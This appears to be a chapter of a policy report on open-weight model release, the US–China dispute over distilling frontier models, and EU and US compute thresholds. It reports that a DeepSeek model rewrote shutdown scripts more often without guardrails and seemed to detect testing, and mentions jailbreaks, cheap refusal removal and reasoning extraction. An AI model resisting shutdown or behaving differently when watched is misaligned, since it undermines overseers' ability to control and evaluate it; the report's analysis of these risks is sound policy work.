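A week earlier, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) had reported the results of a test that DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia AI designed and ran the test, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. The test compared V4 Pro 0813 with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

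The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area. For example, it could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Under the new policy, it would presumably be in L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it under ordinary procedures.

Adaptive jailbreaks lowered the DeepSeek model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, but only for the hosted version. Concordia AI concludes that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities isn't necessarily safer to deploy.

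Yicai Global and 刘 say DeepSeek assigns its L1 tier by comparing models' capabilities, while 程 says it compares their risk. A model that is slightly worse at hacking than its best open rival, but much easier to misuse, would pass the capability comparison and might fail the risk comparison.

Concordia AI also urges caution about the shutdown result described earlier, in which the model rewrote shutdown scripts much more often without guardrails. On such benchmarks, the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in real use. Concordia AI tested the open-weight model only through an API and did not fine-tune it, although a framework written by several of the same researchers calls hostile fine-tuning a necessary part of testing before open release.

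### A framework for other developers

Concordia AI wrote that framework with Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI), which makes the GLM models. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four factors together. Three determine how much danger a release creates: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it enables them to do. The fourth is society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds that resilience.

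The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable next year, for instance if companies that make synthetic DNA start screening all orders for dangerous sequences. The framework gives no formula for this judgement. It also doesn't say whose resilience counts, a question that open weights make unavoidable because a published model is available in every country at once, including those least prepared for it.

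The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and modified versions, including "uncensored" ones. This condition is stricter than DeepSeek's L1, which mainly depends on whether a stronger open model already exists. For a red model, the developer suspends or postpones release.

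Yellow models are harder to deal with because most of the usual controls end once the weights are published. Tse and colleagues recommend intermediate steps, such as access for approved researchers or a period of hosting while the developer evaluates the weights. Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, first letting approved security partners test it, then offering wider access and an API, and publishing the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

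Unlike DeepSeek's policy, the framework doesn't analyse how open release might increase the risk of losing control of a model. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that it does. Concordia AI's shutdown test is at least weak evidence that open release increases this risk, since the behaviour was more than three times as common without the guardrails, which people who download the model don't get.

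### The dispute over restrictions

These policies followed a public argument in the United States. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the performance of American frontier models at a much lower cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models.

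On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website. PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first, and the list later grew to more than 200, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and give customers control over their data. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure.

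Anthropic did not sign. In a statement three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Anthropic instead supports chip export controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

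Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The balance may differ in computer security, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them. This is a good reason to judge each risk area separately, as DeepSeek does.

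Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or products that use open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Expensive mandatory testing could have that effect, though Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

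Some alignment research requires a model's weights and activations, which an API usually doesn't provide. The experiments on weight differences and internal directions described earlier depended on models that anyone could download, so other researchers can repeat them. Limiting access to approved researchers would preserve some of this work, but it would give the developer or a regulator a say in who may check the developer's claims.

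The Next Web also criticizes restrictions on open weights, arguing that restricting one kind of capable model takes the capability away only from people who follow the rules. It compares the letter with Anthropic's own complaint in June, when the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried the government. This is the marginal-risk argument again, which is strongest for abilities that are already widespread and much weaker for an ability that no open model yet has, the situation that DeepSeek's L3 is meant for.

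The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites an incident involving Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July. It arose from models that OpenAI was running on an internal test of hacking ability, and had nothing to do with open weights. The incident illustrates why closed models need strict testing and security too. It doesn't show that open models are equally safe, because a company can at least switch off a model on its own servers.

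### US and Chinese government policy

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The finding is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned models much weaker than Kimi K3.

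The federal government still lets developers decide whether to publish weights. Its recent measures have targeted particular suppliers and models, such as the restrictions on DeepSeek in federal procurement. The June export order was the first to apply to specific AI models instead of chips, according to The Next Web. It restricted access by nationality, and Anthropic switched off both affected models worldwide because it had no practical way to enforce the restriction on a shared cloud service. A similar order on an unreleased open-weight model would in effect ban its publication, since a developer can't check the nationality of everyone who might copy the weights.

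On 16 October 2026, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

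The exemption protects anyone who already builds on published Chinese models. But if a new model contains a listed technology that isn't yet public, its developer might need a licence before first publishing the weights, though through the simpler procedure. The developer would not need a licence to give foreign users access to the same model through an API. The draft could therefore push Chinese companies towards hosting their most advanced models, as DeepSeek's own policy may do. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

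### Counting the safety that others can copy

Easy transfer of alignment between models can help people spread a model's safeguards or remove them. The table shows how far each policy or position accounts for these two effects.

| Policy or position | Removing safeguards | Copying safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Tests without server-side guardrails | Mentions that the community can build safety tools, but gives this no role in the tiers |
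| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | Tests after hostile fine-tuning | Outside the scope of the risk estimate |
| Framework by Tse and colleagues | Calls for tests after hostile fine-tuning | Counts shared safety tools as part of society's resilience |
| The companies' letter | Accepts that modified versions are hard to reverse | Presents safeguards built by the community as a major benefit |
| Anthropic | Says that open models are hard to guard and impossible to recall | Doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop |
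| US measures and China's draft | No general test | No explicit credit |

Tse and colleagues' framework comes closest to counting both. They suggest that shared safety work might allow developers to raise the capability threshold for open models over time, but they don't explain how to measure the benefit. A developer would have to find out how many other people adopted the safeguards and whether the safeguards worked in their models.

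A safety adapter helps a hospital that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the model to comply. Copying alignment between models can therefore reduce accidents, including accidents caused when ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, but it can't make up for deliberate misuse. Of DeepSeek's four risk areas, it would probably help most with loss of control, because nearly everyone who runs an AI agent wants to be able to shut it down.

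Developers can often provide this benefit without publishing their most capable weights. They can release training data, a filter that recognises harmful requests, or an adapter for an older model that is already public. The case for publishing new weights is stronger when they replace a less safe version. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was substantially safer than its predecessor. The release could reduce accidents if careful users switch to the new version, but malicious users can keep using the old one.

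## Restrictions on distilling frontier models

Even if a developer never publishes a model's weights, a rival that collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train another model, a routine technique called distillation. The rival can leave out the safeguards and publish the new model's weights, so some of a closed model's abilities can still spread beyond its developer's control. In 2026, this made distillation the subject of a dispute between the United States and China.

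### What a distiller gets from a hosted model

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a stronger model in training a weaker one. The stronger model can write training examples. Its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering, can also be used as training data if the model reveals it. The stronger model can remove errors from the developer's existing data. It can also grade the weaker model's answers, so that reinforcement learning favours the answers it scores highly.

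Distillation doesn't give the distiller the stronger model's weights. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026), Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't be used to steal a model wholesale. She also described the practice as common. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. Adversarial distillation is unauthorised distillation, in which the distiller breaks the provider's terms or gets around its access controls, usually to build a competing product.

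### The allegations against Chinese companies

The three largest American laboratories all complained publicly about distillation in February 2026. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but did not name the company behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account, alleging that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

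| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors, and it did not publish the underlying records.

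In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the accusation in a joint advisory and widened it to six companies, including Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the campaigns have run since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

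Some details in the advisory are puzzling. It says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. The agencies may have combined several campaigns into one. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so using its outputs is very different from breaking into a closed service.

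At the end of September, OpenAI disclosed another campaign that began in early July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators did not compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

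China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. A commentary from Fudan University calls the American response a new round of technology controls, which it attributes to unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

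### How much the data was worth

CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It says that even a third of this data would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The alleged exchanges were also divided very unequally among the companies, with DeepSeek accounting for less than 1%. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's own fine-tuning data.

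CNAS also argues that these companies would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation weren't worthwhile. It probably is, but it is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it isn't essential. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, all the Claude data would have cost the three companies about $2–6 million in total. The security agencies say Chinese companies cut their costs further by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them.

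Directly measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that such training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be even the main reason that Chinese companies keep up, and warns against policies that assume their advances come only from theft. Her view seems better supported, because the size of a campaign is evidence of effort, not of how much the resulting model improved.

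Estimates of what American companies lose, including a figure of up to $6 billion a year, are even less certain. They depend on assumptions about how many customers a Chinese model won because of distillation and how many of those would otherwise have paid for an American one, and the $6 billion figure means little without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese model earns $1 billion a year and its American rival costs five times as much. If distillation won a quarter of those sales, and a fifth of that business would otherwise have gone to the American company, the company loses $250 million in revenue. If both shares are one half, it loses $1.25 billion.

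### The American response

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on adversarial distillation. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities on an industrial scale. He also conceded that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the administration promised to promote information-sharing, help companies detect extraction and work with them on ways to hold offenders accountable. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS called for more specific accountability mechanisms and for a policy on the link between distillation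 and access to advanced chips.

Congress has considered going further. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the House of Representatives on 15 April. As introduced, it defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, where the person doing it

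- gets around technical, contractual or geographic controls,
- uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or
- breaks terms of service that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs.

Any one of these is enough. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as how many requests were made, how much they focused on particular capabilities, or when they were made relative to the development of another model. The bill exempts training that follows the terms or has the owner's permission.

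The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers who supply them with accounts, and would publish a list of attackers. A committee of agencies would then vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The president could also freeze their U.S. assets. The bill covers foreign attackers in any country, so a Canadian start-up that broke a provider's terms could appear on the public list.

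The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43–0 on 22 April. In June Huizenga proposed attaching the bill to a larger House measure through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no Entity List sanctions over distillation had followed by mid-October. In mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill and pursue such sanctions against the accused laboratories.

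A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop.

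Information-sharing has advanced further than sanctions. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange details of attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft. They need to share these details because a distiller can spread requests for one model across its developer's own service and several cloud companies, each of which sees only the requests it receives. Cloud companies have less reason than model developers to look for distillation, and they often promise customers not to share their requests with those developers. H.R. 8283 would add a confidential channel to the Commerce Department, but CNAS's analysis suggests that these privacy promises would remain an obstacle.

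### Hiding the reasoning

Developers have made their models harder to distil. In October Anthropic began to restrict how users can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which Zhou says limits the extraction of reasoning. OpenAI described its defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company bans networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). In an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

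OpenAI also tested whether a student model learns more from a teacher's full reasoning than from the summaries and final answers that users normally see. It trained copies of the same student on one or the other. After fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, the copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to reduce what a distiller can gain, though a distiller can still learn from the summaries.

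O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. It isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and an operator who can't see it may notice only after the agent has done damage. Developers can still monitor the reasoning on their own servers, so this defence against copying moves some oversight from customers to the developer.

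### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

The safety case for restrictions is that a distilled model gains the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says such models are unlikely to keep those safeguards, and NSTM-4 says distillers can deliberately strip out security protocols, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says more cautiously that malicious actors can copy core capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures.

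Filters, monitoring and account bans don't transfer, because they stay on the provider's servers. Whether refusals transfer depends on what the distiller asks. Anthropic says the three campaigns concentrated on reasoning, tool use and coding. Answers on these subjects would contain few refusals for a student model to learn from. Most of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 became less safe, which fits this explanation. But distillation doesn't always remove good behaviour. Askin and colleagues restored alignment in damaged models by distilling from an aligned teacher.

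DeepSeek's alleged campaign included some distillation of behaviour. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A developer could use the same method to collect Claude's refusals to help with weapons, so Chinese laboratories may lack American safeguards partly because they haven't tried to copy them.

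To judge a ban on distillation, we should compare the distilled model with the one the same developer would have built without distillation, rather than with the American original, as people usually do. The developer's own model wouldn't have had the American safeguards either. The more convincing concern is that distillation gives less careful developers dangerous abilities sooner, and OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment supports this.

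A ban would also hinder people who want to copy good behaviour. Suppose a company wants its open model to refuse dangerous medical requests as carefully as Claude does. It might send Claude thousands of such requests and train its model on the replies, which could break Anthropic's terms even though it wants only the refusals. H.R. 8283 covers the extraction of "capabilities" and doesn't specify whether refusals are one, but it lets officials treat thousands of similar requests on a narrow subject as evidence of an attack. The company could still use an open-weight teacher, a public dataset or Anthropic's published constitution, but it would lose access to the closed models, which may be the best teachers.

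### Telling lawful use from an attack

Anthropic acknowledges that a single distillation request can look harmless, such as a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. An ordinary business might use the same prompt, and Anthropic becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Toner warns that many ways to restrict distillation will probably flag legitimate customers by mistake.

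The security agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would give distillers worse training data. Wrongly suspecting a customer would matter more under this policy than under one of blocking accounts. A hospital that sent many similar requests might get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a customer with a blocked account could complain.

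Maldonado (2026) supports the aim of H.R. 8283 in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but wants changes that protect legitimate research. 何 (2026) explains the main objections in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect rewrite the conditions for federal sanctions by changing its terms. Critics want to limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to add explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. This definition would cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes but not a researcher who misread a contract.

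They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone on the list of attackers. The bill as introduced forbids officials from publishing companies' confidential information without permission, and much of the evidence would come from those companies. A company might therefore be listed on evidence supplied by an American competitor without being able to find out why.

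Some people find American AI companies' complaints about distillation less persuasive because the companies themselves face lawsuits from media organisations, artists and other creators for allegedly training on their work without permission or payment. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* points out this irony. A company that defends training on other people's published work will find it harder to argue that training on its model's outputs is theft, although the two practices differ in that the alleged distillers used false accounts to get around access controls.

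### Permission to distil

Because H.R. 8283 exempts training that a model's owner authorises, American companies could license distillation. CNAS notes that some developers, including OpenAI, already offer tools that let business customers distil the developers' models into custom versions. Developers that obey the terms of service are currently at a disadvantage to Chinese laboratories that allegedly get distillation data through false accounts. Allowing American open-weight developers to distil these models too could help them compete.

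A licence could also require the new developer to copy refusals along with skills and to test the model before publishing it. But once the weights were public, anyone could remove the refusals or distil the model again. CNAS worries that once one Chinese laboratory has distilled an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from that laboratory's models. Laboratories could also distil an American open-weight model directly, without false accounts.

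A narrower licence would avoid much of this problem. A company could let anyone train on its model's refusals and other safety-related answers, but still forbid training on its coding or hacking outputs. This would give competitors little they could sell, so it should barely weaken the company's own reason to invest in safety. It would also give developers who want safer models a legal way to learn from the best closed ones.

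## Compute thresholds and cheap modification

A distilled model can gain much of its teacher's ability with a small fraction of the teacher's training. This is a problem for laws that presume an AI model needs extra oversight when its training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (operations on decimal numbers). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but changing a model's behaviour can take less than a ten-millionth of that.

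### Why laws count operations

Regulators can't test a model before it is trained, but its developer can estimate the training compute in advance because it has to reserve chips before training starts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should make this estimate before pretraining and notify the Commission within two weeks if it exceeds the threshold. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30%.

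For most language models, a simple formula is accurate enough:

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, computing the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token. One of the Commission's examples has 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with 32 billion parameters and the same amount of text would need about 3.5 × 10²⁴.

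Compute is also a rough guide to capability. Models improve fairly predictably as developers add parameters and training text, a pattern known as scaling laws. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe these laws as the foundation of compute thresholds. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, but uses it for now because developers can estimate it easily and because the Commission considers it infeasible to list precisely which capabilities matter.

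The number of models a compute threshold covers depends heavily on where it is set. Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, but none known to exceed 10²⁶, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that the government has since revoked.

### The European rules

The AI Act places duties on a model's provider, usually the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The table shows how compute determines those duties.

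| Category | Compute test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Above 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Also model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Modifier who becomes a provider | Above one third of the original model's training compute | Duties limited to the modification, or the full set if the original has systemic risk |

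A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it is not among the most capable models. However, the European Commission won't exempt a model because its developer has added safeguards, so a well-aligned model and a badly aligned one with the same abilities fall into the same category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

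The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still has the figure of 10²⁵ and lets the Commission change it without new legislation. The Commission may do so, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk would have to wait. The guidelines also appear to be unchanged. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates them to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake, since the Commission's own text is dated exactly a year earlier.

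Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models if they release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and basic information about it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

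Many "open" licences don't qualify. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or payment for use above a certain scale. The Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open licences have revenue thresholds, so they would probably be excluded, while MIT and Apache 2.0 should qualify.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding, this happens only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use the one-third rule in the table as an indication of such a change. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

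Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change N, so N cancels out of the comparison. The test is then whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For the 32-billion-parameter model above, a third would be 6 trillion tokens.

An earlier, stricter draft set the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for any modification, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final rule sets a threshold at least ten times as high for any model above 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit because the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive paperwork.

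The rule also applies to each modifier separately. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original training compute, they use 90% in total, but none of them becomes a provider. Several developers often modify the same open-weight model, so this could matter as modifications get larger.

A company can also become the provider of a model it did not train. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, regardless of how much anyone has changed the model.

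### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by its developer. Most of the duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish their safety frameworks. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used that much compute or intends to, so someone who adds an adapter to a frontier model has no duties under the law.

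New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the act applies to developers above the same revenue threshold and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

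The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered distillation. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, so this clause is more useful as an example of what a legislature could do than as a guide to current duties. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, $5 million buys roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that R1's fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a thousandth of what $5 million buys, so the clause would have covered only much larger distillation projects.

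California had earlier tried to cover large modifications. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned frontier model as a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The compute figure is 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, close to the fraction the Commission later chose. In his veto message, the governor questioned whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computation instead of its actual risks.

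### How far typical modifications fall below the limits

The following figures are calculations from the formula and from numbers given earlier. Suppose someone tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, roughly the size of the insecure-code dataset that can cause emergent misalignment. That is 3 million tokens, so the compute is

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

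This is about 17 million times smaller than 10²⁵. Training an adapter takes about a third less compute because it doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights. Adding a weight difference to an 8-billion-parameter model takes one addition per parameter, or 8 × 10⁹ operations.

The table compares these and two other modifications with the one-third rule. It assumes 18 trillion training tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter model. For Kimi K2.5, it assumes that the tester who removed the model's refusals spent the full $500 on H100s running at half their peak speed.

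| Modification | Operations | One-third limit | Limit divided by operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a weight difference, 8 billion parameters | 8 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 30 trillion |
| Tuning on 6,000 examples, 32 billion parameters | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 million |
| Removing refusals from Kimi K2.5 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 7,000 |
| Continued pretraining of SEA-LION v4.8, 30 billion parameters | 6.5 × 10²¹ | At least 3.3 × 10²² | At least 5 |

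The SEA-LION figure comes from multiplying the number of GPUs by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, a method the Commission accepts as an alternative to the formula. The run used 32 H200s for 114 hours, again assumed to work at half their peak speed. The run would have exceeded the limit in the Commission's draft but is well below the final one. So a national programme can train a model on another 150 billion tokens without becoming its provider under the one-third rule.

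Merging models could have the opposite result. When a developer combines the weights of existing models, the Commission counts the compute used to train them towards the new model's total. Someone who merged two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each could end up above 10²⁵ FLOP without doing any training. The guidelines don't specify whether a downloaded weight difference counts in the same way, or how to avoid counting shared compute twice when both models come from the same pretraining run.

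### Missed capabilities and missed changes in behaviour

Critics argue that compute thresholds miss some models with dangerous capabilities and also miss changes in a model's behaviour. There is good evidence for both claims, but the two problems need different remedies.

Compute thresholds can miss capable models such as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about seven times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens using about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That puts Kimi K2.5 near 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 60% of the European threshold and 6% of the Californian one. Yet the safety evaluation described earlier found that its capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Regulators can cover such models by lowering the threshold, counting more kinds of compute or designating individual models.

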